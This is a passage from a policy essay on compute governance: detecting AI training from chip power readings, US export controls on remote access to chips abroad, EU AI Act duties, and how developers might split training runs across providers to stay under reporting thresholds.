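*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the second half of this idea on one H200. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work, which meant running a small language model or leaving the chip idle, with no examples of training. Over a day of recordings, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

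One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for a single chip. At the same rate, 20,000 chips would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day. A provider could ignore most of them by investigating only when many chips triggered alarms at the same time, since a large training run needs many chips. But a software update or a new model might also change the readings on thousands of chips at once, and the inspector would then need fresh recordings.

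The method also depends on trustworthy recordings. Kimpson found that incomplete or corrupted recordings could make the detector miss training without raising any alarm. The test used a model with only 168 million weights, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on the much larger models that regulators care about.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning blurs the boundary between training a model and running it. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, even though it is part of training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) timed the first 60 steps of one such run. Generating attempts took 49% of the time, or 58% when the answers were longer.

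Some developers use separate chips for updating the model and running it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with up to 1,920 chips for updating and 8,576 for running. At full size, about 82% of the chips would be generating attempts, and a classifier that assessed each chip separately would probably label those chips as serving users.

Readings from the whole cluster could correct that mistake. In Reflection's system, the chips that update the model repeatedly send new weights to the chips that run it, and receive completed attempts in return. An ordinary service does not need to replace its weights so often, and it sends its answers to users outside the cluster. A provider that records which servers exchange data, and how much, might therefore recognise the pattern.

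Other developers use the same chips for both jobs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system where every chip alternates between running the model and training it, so a provider has no separate transfer of weights to notice. Kimpson's results offer some hope, because the detector recognised training that alternated with inference. But none of the three studies from 2026 included reinforcement learning, so its effect on their accuracy is unknown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge.

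Reinforcement learning also complicates the count of operations. A law has to specify whether the operations used to generate attempts count towards the training threshold. If the law excluded them, a provider would ignore up to 82% of the chips in Reflection's system. If it included them, the provider would have to separate them from the operations the same customer used to serve the public.

### Confidential computing

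Providers normally promise not to look at customers' code and data. Confidential computing gives customers a technical guarantee by keeping code and data in a protected part of the chip that the provider cannot read. Nvidia's H100 supports it, as do recent server processors from AMD and Intel.

A provider using confidential computing still knows how many chips the customer has rented, how much power they draw and how much data passes between servers. From this it can calculate an upper limit on how many operations the chips perform and look for signs of training at cluster level. But it may lose some node-level readings, because the H100 switches off its performance counters in confidential mode to stop others from using them to infer what the chip is doing.

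The same hardware could let a customer prove selected facts without revealing anything else. Suppose a developer wants to show that a run used fewer than 10^26 operations. The developer and the regulator first agree on a small program that counts operations. Each chip loads the program into its protected area and produces a signed attestation that identifies the software it is running. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and confirms that the software is the agreed program. The program then issues a signed total, and the regulator learns nothing else about the model or its data.

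The proof would cover only the chips that took part. The regulator would need the provider's billing records to check that the developer had not left any out, and those records would not include chips rented from other providers. The counting program would also have to identify which operations belonged to which run.

A developer could in principle use the same approach to prove that it had run a particular safety test or had not used certain training data. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use, and that researchers had done less work on proofs about training than on proofs about finished models. Two years later, *Beyond Training* lists turning verification tools into usable products as the main obstacle to every form of oversight it considers. Researchers have also found ways to defeat the protections in some of this hardware, especially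 when an attacker has physical access. That is a smaller problem in the cloud, where the provider guards the chips, than in a cluster that the developer owns.

### Proving how a model was trained

Another kind of proof relies on repeating part of the work. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code, data and settings needed to get from one copy to the next. An inspector chooses a few intervals, repeats the training in a data centre that both sides trust, and checks that the results match. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 operations would take 1,000 H100s about 34 days at 34% utilisation.

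*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, sets two requirements for such a proof. Running the declared work must produce the claimed results, and faking the record must be impractical without doing the work. Compute accounting helps with the second, because a developer cannot secretly use much more computing to construct a false record if an inspector knows how much the developer had.

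This method reveals much more than billing records, because the code and data have to enter the trusted data centre. Ideally, the centre would report only whether the declaration was true. Scher and Thiergart judge that the method is not yet mature, and that making the centre secure enough for both sides could require new hardware or very strict security.

Reinforcement learning could make a training run even harder to repeat exactly. In Reflection's system, different chips may run different versions of the model at the same time, and the version can change partway through an attempt. The company records which version produced each word or part of a word, but only to monitor its own training. An inspector would need a record at least that detailed to repeat the run exactly.

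## How far national law reaches clusters abroad

A compute provider will check its customers only if some government can make it, and many large clusters are outside the countries that most want to monitor them. The best-documented case is China. Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

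### The rental gap

The gap came from how American law defines an export. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. The customer sends in data and receives results, but the chips stay where they are. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre could therefore serve customers in countries where shipping the same chips would require a licence.

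The rules on sales were much stricter. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company operates in Singapore. In 2025 it became unclear whether this requirement still applied, because the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to another part of the regulations and the Trump administration then announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it did. But the guidance covered only who could receive chips, so a Malaysian company could still buy chips for a data centre in Johor and rent them to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that could not buy them itself.

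Press reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that Chinese companies used this gap on a growing scale. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers. That November it reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in a Jakarta data centre. In December the Financial Times reported that Tencent had contracted for much of the roughly 15,000 Blackwells belonging to Datasection, a Japanese company. Early in 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia.

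In a more recent case, a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). The United States has since put Speedmatrix on the Entity List, along with Megaspeed, a Singapore provider that it suspects of diverting chips to China.

Nobody has published a total, and some of the planned clusters may not be working yet. But the reported sizes matter, because 36,000 Blackwells running at 34% utilisation and 16-bit precision could perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would not have required an independent Malaysian provider to report such a run, because it applied only to American providers and the foreign companies that resold their services.

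### What the November 2026 rule requires

The bureau closed much of the gap with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule rarely uses the term "artificial intelligence" because an executive order has replaced it with "Super Intelligence". Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen before.

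The main requirement is that suppliers get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will give companies from certain countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. These countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The bureau will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

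A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. This differs from the beneficial-ownership test that banks use. A Singapore company with a 30% Chinese shareholder would have a Chinese beneficial owner under a 25% threshold, but its ultimate parent might still be in Singapore. The rule still expects data centres and exporters to investigate any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A start-up that moves its headquarters out of China, as Manus did in moving to Singapore in 2025, may be a difficult case.

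A Malaysian operator that bought 4,000 H100s in 2025 for European customers would need a licence to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou, even though the chips arrived lawfully and would not move. Morrison Foerster note that this requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale.

The operator could not avoid the requirement by renting out 400 chips at each of two linked sites. The rule counts data centres as one system if they share resources and balance work over a network. Two sites with no such link would count separately, which gives an operator a reason not to link them.

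Putting the chips in a foreign-made server does not avoid the controls either. American re-export rules normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but the November rule has no such exemption.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. This is stricter than the May guidance, which allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using their existing chips until further notice.

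A separate rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers will be, because the bureau considers diversion more likely there. American-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption covers only this rule, so an American cloud company in Singapore would still need a licence to supply a large amount of computing power to a Chinese customer.

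Under the rule, Commerce will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may respond with import restrictions, new chip licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system, and may put companies in those countries on the Entity List.

All this checks customers for one purpose, and it doesn't cover what a French or American customer is training. The monthly reports cover chip shipments to American companies, not what the chips are used for. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China comes closer to routine reporting of users. Its Federal Register text requires licence applicants to list remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, China or seven other places.

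### What 12,000,000 TPP means

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the American export-control measure of chip performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or about 300 of the newer GB200s. Nvidia sells GB200s in 72-chip racks, so 300 of them fill just over four racks.

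TPP avoids the 2023 AI order's ambiguity about number formats. Switching an H100 from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles its operations per second but halves the bit length, so its TPP stays the same.

To find out how much training this allows, divide the threshold by 16. The result is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40% utilisation, over the 31.5 million seconds in a year:

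7.5 × 10^17 × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

A customer just under the threshold could perform roughly 10^25 operations a year and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. At two dollars per chip-hour, the 760 chips would cost about $13 million a year.

The threshold is low compared with earlier proposals. The 38,000 H100s that could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days have about 50 times as much processing power. The rule would also cover a rented cluster like the one DeepSeek used to train V3, whose 2,048 chips had almost three times the threshold's TPP. But DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, so a customer renting just under the threshold could repeat that training in about five months. The rule makes frontier training on rented chips much harder for Chinese companies, but still allows them to train efficient models like V3.

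TPP measures a rate, so the length of the job doesn't matter. A Chinese bank that rents 1,000 H100s to answer customers' questions needs a licensed provider just as a developer training a model does. This fits the rule's aim of limiting both the training and the running of advanced models, but the threshold would be a poor way to find out who is training them.

The November rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and approved data centres. Most other countries would each have had a quota of about 790 million TPP over three years, or 50,000 H100s. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models, including models that someone trained lawfully and then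 copied abroad. The United States never enforced any of this, and the November rule does not replace the control on weights.

### Why American law can follow a chip abroad

Commerce requires a licence to send the chips abroad, or transfer them within a foreign country, for a restricted use. It did not redefine rented computing as an export. Wiley's lawyers therefore consider the 2009 position much narrower, but not entirely overturned.

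Congress gave the department this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The power extends to many goods that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, American controls can apply to a chip made abroad if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. The United States can therefore regulate a sale by a Taiwanese server maker to a Malaysian data centre. Morrison Foerster note that the November rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps this provision's worldwide reach for advanced chips.

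The legal argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips already in a foreign data centre. American regulations count a change in an item's end use or end user within a country as a transfer, so Commerce can treat the arrival of a new Chinese tenant as one. An operator might answer that it still owns and runs the chips and is only selling a service, which is close to the bureau's own reasoning in 2009.

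The argument is even weaker for an operator that already served Chinese customers and has changed nothing. An operator that misses the 90-day deadline faces "future export restrictions", so it could lose access to later chips. Commerce may have chosen that threat because punishing the existing service would be harder to justify. The rule also includes claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable". They could expose any provider that relied on the 2009 opinion to penalties for past business.

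Courts may not settle these questions soon, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review. The act also let Commerce impose the rule without first asking for comments, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Providers can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggest that they focus on the threshold and how the rule adds linked sites together.

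Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025 and which would let Commerce control remote access directly. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but there is no sign that the Senate has. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) lists several other chip bills before the Senate. Supporters of the November rule can say that the House wanted to make an existing power explicit, while opponents can say that it would not have needed a bill if Commerce already had the power.

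The act would also address a case that the November rule appears not to cover. The rule applies to chips sent to foreign countries or transferred within them, so a provider that rents out chips in Virginia to a Chinese company seems to need no licence. American law currently controls a Chinese company's use of 1,000 H100s more tightly in Johor than in the United States. The unfinished 2024 draft would have required the Virginia provider to verify the customer and report a large training run.

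### How other governments have responded

Malaysia has mostly cooperated. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply and Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify how the rule affects services to third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He planned to inform all 117 approved data centre projects once he knew the requirements. But he also said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips and could not "simply accuse" them.

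Malaysia has good reason to be careful. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor across the economy, with about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion from China. Malaysia can therefore lose a great deal by defying Washington, and a smaller but still large amount by turning Chinese customers away.

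Before the American rule appeared, Malaysia was already considering a law to let the government monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Such a law could matter more for monitoring training than the American rule does, because Malaysian officials can enter a building in Johor and demand its records, while American officials need permission from Malaysian officials or the operator. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of them (CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026)). Singapore has also worked with American investigators, although its inquiry concerns false declarations about where servers went, not who rented them.

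China's commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026). Since 2021, Chinese regulations have let the government forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified. If it used them here, a data centre operator with business in both China and the United States might be unable to obey both countries' laws.

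American allies have made the same objection before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and the United States lifted the sanctions within months. The November rule rests on a similar claim to control what foreigners do with American technology. It is more likely to last, because data centres need a steady supply of new chips and have few other suppliers.

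Investors have reacted faster than regulators. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money. A former manager of a Malaysian project, speaking anonymously less than two weeks after the rule was announced, guessed that up to half of South-East Asia's signed future capacity "may not happen". He added that operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity in advance and reserved half of it for Chinese clients, which would make large cancellations plausible.

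### The European approach

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based and wherever they trained it. A Chinese company that trained a model in Johor and sold access to it in Paris would have the same duties as a French company that trained one in Lyon.

These duties include keeping technical documentation, which must cover the computing power used in training, and publishing a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there. If training takes more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A cluster at the American TPP threshold could perform about that many operations in a year. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand information,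 evaluate a model, order its withdrawal from the market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Selling to Europeans is a more familiar basis for jurisdiction than having bought an American chip. It also covers developers that own their clusters and developers that use Chinese chips, while the American rental rule can cover neither. Because it treats American, Chinese and European developers alike, the accusation of long-arm jurisdiction is harder to sustain.

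But the act applies only if the developer wants European customers. A company that trains a model for its own research, or sells it only in China, has no obligations to the Commission. The act also excludes military and national-security uses. It therefore misses some of the models that governments worry about most, and a developer that expected trouble could stay out of the EU.

The Commission may also learn of a training run only after it ends. The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can expire before training ends, so it should get early warning from an honest developer that plans to sell in Europe. But a developer that decides to enter the European market later may have finished training long before it first contacts the Commission. The act does not require compute providers to report their customers, so the Commission has no list of large rentals to check developers' statements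 against. It can question a company whose model appears on the market, but it has no comparable way to notice a company whose model stays off the market.

European regulators therefore learn more about what a developer did, while American officials learn more about who has access to the hardware. Neither would routinely learn that a Brazilian company, for example, had rented 38,000 chips in Indonesia to train a model for domestic use. American officials might know about the cluster, because the location rule would require a licence to ship the chips there, but the customer-based rule would not apply to the Brazilian company.

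### Would users move elsewhere?

Opponents of customer checks often predict that users will go to countries with weaker rules. The Chinese rentals are the best evidence that large developers can do this. After the United States stopped Chinese developers from importing advanced chips in 2022, they found other companies to buy the chips and used them remotely. Training suits this arrangement because it doesn't need a fast connection to the public. A developer can carry the data in by hand, as the engineers in Malaysia did, and bring back a model that fits on a few hard drives.

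But those companies moved because American law barred them from buying the chips at all. A duty to identify oneself is a much smaller burden, and a developer with no reason to hide would gain little by rebuilding its operations in another country. The Chinese case shows that strict prohibitions drive customers abroad, but it provides little evidence about whether an identification requirement alone would do the same.

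Moving to another country also achieves less than it did before November. The American customer-based rule applies to data centres wherever they are, so a Chinese company faces the same legal test in Kenya, Japan or Malaysia. Japan is not one of the five countries that need a special licence, but Datasection's reported rental to Tencent would be many times the threshold. Chinese tenants should not escape the rule in the United Arab Emirates either, although its government and approved companies gained licence-free access to advanced chips in July 2026, according to the Federal Register.

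Enforcement will still vary. An operator in a country with few inspectors may serve a Chinese customer and hope to avoid detection, and a developer might try to spread its work over several unconnected sites. Commerce can respond by adding countries to the list of five or cutting off their chip supply. That threat works well against Malaysia, which wants many more chips, but less well against an operator that already has all the hardware it needs.

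A monitoring regime for developers of every nationality would be easier to evade. If the United States required American clouds to report every large training run, a German developer could avoid the rule by renting from an independent provider in the Gulf. The November rule would not prevent this, because the developer is not Chinese. Washington could add a similar condition to chip exports, requiring every foreign buyer to identify and report its largest customers. The legal method already exists, but allies that accepted a rule aimed at China might resist one aimed at their own companies.

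Using chips that America cannot control is the more lasting way to avoid its rules. Huawei makes the leading Chinese alternative, but supply has been short. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of which would stay in China. That is tiny compared with the 13 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, though Huawei's production has probably grown since that estimate.

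The US government has also tried to discourage foreign use of these chips. In May 2025 the bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. That month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the announcement about a day later. The November rule also makes it harder for designers in countries that need a licence to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

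These measures slow the move to other chips but also give China more reason to pay for it. Egan and Heim predicted this in 2023, when they argued for monitoring most Chinese cloud customers instead of banning them. In the short run, the shortage of alternatives favours the United States. Over a decade, a developer that can buy enough Chinese chips will be outside both American export controls and any register that relies on American manufacturers.

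### A common standard for compute providers

If developers can avoid one country's rules by training abroad, governments could agree on the same rules. One model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members agree on standards for customer checks, write them into their own laws, and inspect one another. The FATF cannot fine anyone, but it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere are more suspicious of customers from those countries. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

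*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar arrangement for AI. An international body would certify countries whose regulation met agreed standards. Members would restrict trade with uncertified countries, including exports of specialised chips.

Applied to compute, the standard might require every provider to verify customers above a common threshold and report their largest training runs to the provider's own government. Governments would exchange only selected information, as BSA and Allison and Triolo proposed. Local officials would enforce the standard because they can inspect a site. A country that failed its review could find advanced chips harder to buy.

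This kind of pressure can work. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper that being put on the FATF's list for closer monitoring reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Chips should be easier to withhold than money because so few companies make them.

The FATF's record on ownership checks is less encouraging. Its 2022 review found that about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws on beneficial ownership, but only 9% were enforcing them effectively. By then the FATF had spent three decades working with banks, which understand finance far better than most governments understand compute. An AI standard would cover fewer companies, which should make supervision easier, but countries that earn money from data centres would be just as tempted to pass a law and not enforce it.

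China is the harder problem. It joined the FATF in 2007 because it also wanted to stop money laundering, but it has no similar reason to join a compute body whose main work would be finding Chinese customers in Malaysia. The November rule already resembles an FATF list, except that one government writes it alone and the penalty is losing access to chips. China might consider a standard that covered every large developer, including American ones, and gave each government the same information.

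The United States is in a weak position to propose that today, because it expects foreign data centres to investigate who owns their customers but has not finished the rule that would require its own cloud companies to do the same.

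## Whether training can be split between providers or kept under a threshold

A developer could stay out of providers' reports without going abroad by renting from several providers in one country, so that each supplies less compute than the legal reporting threshold. Bank regulators have dealt with the same tactic for decades and call it structuring.

### From cash deposits to training runs

American banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their cash into smaller deposits over several days or several banks. Egan and Heim note that evasion grew after the 1985 fine on the Bank of Boston. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in 1986. Even someone who earned the cash honestly can commit it, because the crime is avoiding the report.

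A bank can catch clumsy attempts to stay under the reporting threshold by adding up a customer's deposits, and staff who notice a string of $9,500 deposits can file a suspicious activity report. A customer who uses several banks is harder to catch because each bank sees only its own part, and compute providers have the same problem when a customer splits a training run between them.

A developer could split a training run in either of two ways. It could train at several providers at once, with the sites exchanging results as they go. Or it could train at one provider for a time, save the half-finished model and continue at the next. Suppose a developer divides the earlier example, 38,000 H100s for 90 days, equally among five providers:

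| | One provider | Five providers at once | Five providers in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at each provider | 38,000 | 7,600 | 38,000 |
| Days at each provider | 90 | 90 | 18 |
| Operations at each provider | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second at each provider | 3.8 × 10^19 | 7.5 × 10^18 | 3.8 × 10^19 |

In both kinds of split, each provider would count only a fifth of the threshold, which is too little to trigger even the first alert in Egan and Heim's scheme, at 50%. A rule based on each provider's total would therefore miss the run.

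For this reason, Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the rate as well as the total. A developer that moves from one provider to the next still needs all 38,000 chips at each one to finish in 90 days. A developer that uses all five providers at once needs only a fifth of the chips at each, so the law would need a lower rate threshold to catch it.

Official rate thresholds have varied widely. The 2023 AI order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would not have covered any of the three cases in the table, including the undivided run. The November 2026 export rule has a threshold of about 760 H100s, so it would cover all three, but only if the customer came from China or another listed country.

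A regulator that wanted to catch split runs by anyone could work out the threshold it needed:

rate threshold = total operations ÷ (number of providers × utilisation × longest duration in seconds)

Catching a run of 10^26 operations divided among five providers and lasting up to 180 days would require a threshold of about 3.8 × 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 3,800 H100s, assuming 34% utilisation.

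Many more customers would have to go through the checks. The company that used 5,000 H100s to answer its users' questions took almost two years to reach the threshold on totals, but it would exceed this one on its first day. At two dollars per chip-hour, renting 3,800 chips for a week costs about $1.3 million, compared with $165 million for the whole training run. The law could exempt short rentals, but developers could then avoid the checks by dividing a run into more, shorter stages.

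### How many providers a developer would need

Heim and colleagues doubt that many developers could split a frontier run without someone noticing. Each new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is slightly above the current generation, a developer working on the next one would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Few companies can supply that much compute, and a developer that approached all of them would attract attention.

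This argument is good as long as the threshold rises with the compute used to train frontier models, but it is weaker for a threshold that has stayed at 10^26 operations since 2023. A developer that wanted to use 2 × 10^26 operations could split the training among three providers and stay below the threshold at each one.

A provider can easily add up a customer's work across its own data centres. The customer's work with other providers is harder to interpret, even when it is public knowledge, because large developers have ordinary reasons to use several, such as getting enough chips and depending less on any one supplier. Anthropic, for example, has used Amazon, Google and Microsoft and has contracted for SpaceX's chips.

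### Why distance slows training down

Training at one provider after another takes very little communication, because the developer copies the model only when switching providers. Training at several sites at once is much harder. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips process a batch of data, make a small improvement to the model's weights and share it with the other chips, several times a second. Fast cables inside a data centre make this possible.

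In the simplest method of training across sites, each site holds a complete copy of the model and works on different data. After every batch, the sites average their changes so that the copies stay identical. Each site therefore has to send an update as large as the model itself:

seconds per exchange = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ link speed in bits per second

A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Sending that over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 64 seconds.

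The delay matters because it comes after every batch. A run of 10^26 operations would train this model on about 42 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a batch size of 63 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3. At that size the run would have about 660,000 batches, and the 38,000 chips would process each one in about 12 seconds. They would then wait 64 seconds for the exchange, so the 90-day run would take about 19 months.

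Ordinary internet connections are far slower. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed.

### Methods that exchange updates less often

In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method that greatly reduces the waiting. Each site trains its copy alone for many batches, then sends the total change in its weights. The system averages these changes and uses the result to update a shared model. Every site then starts again from the updated model.

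According to Epoch AI, sites can train alone for up to 500 batches with only a small loss of quality. In the example, they would exchange updates every 98 minutes instead of every 12 seconds. The exchanges would add about a day in total to the 90-day run.

Later versions removed other obstacles. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while the chips keep working, so the link never has to carry the whole model at once. It also shortens each number in the update to four bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which Google published in April 2026, describes a third version that no longer requires the sites to stay synchronized. A central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. If a site fails, the others continue, and the failed site can rejoin later.

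Google has tried this outside a simulation. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can often provide. Models trained with the method scored an average of 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. The savings in communication are less certain at larger scale. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, against 198 for conventional training.

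Updates may also become smaller. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Sending five bits per value instead of 16 tripled the number of values the link could carry, with almost no loss of quality. But that result came from a model with only 22,000 weights, and the paper's larger tests did not settle how much precision a language model needs late in training.

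Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because most of the chips only generate attempts and can keep using a slightly outdated copy of the model until a new one arrives. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that used more than 800 machines connected over the internet. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. The work of developing a model becomes easier to divide as reinforcement learning makes up more of it.

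### The largest split runs so far

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates work at several distant sites. In decentralised training, many participants contribute chips and no central organisation is in charge. Kryś et al. note that no project had fully achieved decentralised training.

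The largest developers already use distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, though neither has published how far apart the centres were. Developers do this mainly because a single site may not be able to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will build larger single sites first. Such runs barely weaken customer checks, because every site is enormous and one company usually buys the compute for all of them. But they mean that a regulator cannot treat training at several sites as a sign of evasion.

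Training runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model with 10 billion weights, took about 6 × 10^22 operations to train. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* names Covenant-72B as the largest published run using a DiLoCo-type method as of May 2026. That run took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a two-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but Epoch AI concluded that they were unlikely to catch up this decade.

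That is less reassuring when the threshold is fixed, because it does not rise with the frontier. If the compute used in training runs over the internet grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, it would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 2027 and reach 10^26 around the start of 2028. But growth may already be slowing, because Covenant-72B is no larger than the biggest runs Epoch AI had counted by the end of 2025.

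The supply of chips could also limit growth. The largest volunteer computing network so far is Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to medical research. Epoch AI calculates that a network with Folding@home's peak speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. If people invested as much in such a network as they have in Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, it could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations.

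These projects mostly operate in the open, so a government can learn about them by reading their websites. But no provider could report a customer above the threshold, because each participant supplies only a small part of the compute. Kryś and colleagues add that a fully decentralised run would have no obvious person to hold responsible and no central point where a regulator could shut it down.

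### What evasion would cost

A run split among a few large providers would probably lose little efficiency. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to reducing training compute by a factor of 1.5. If using five sites lost that much, the developer would have to rent about $250 million of chip time instead of $165 million to get the same model. A company legally barred from training might pay the extra $85 million to avoid an identity check, but a company with nothing to hide would be unlikely to.

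Evasion would cost far more under a rule that also required owners to register small clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* models the strictest proposal in the literature, which would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. It assumes that the developer uses ordinary internet connections and can take up to two years. On those assumptions, the hardware for an unregistered run would cost roughly:

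| Size of run | Hardware cost | Where the threshold comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | $1.6 million | A proposed international ban on larger runs |
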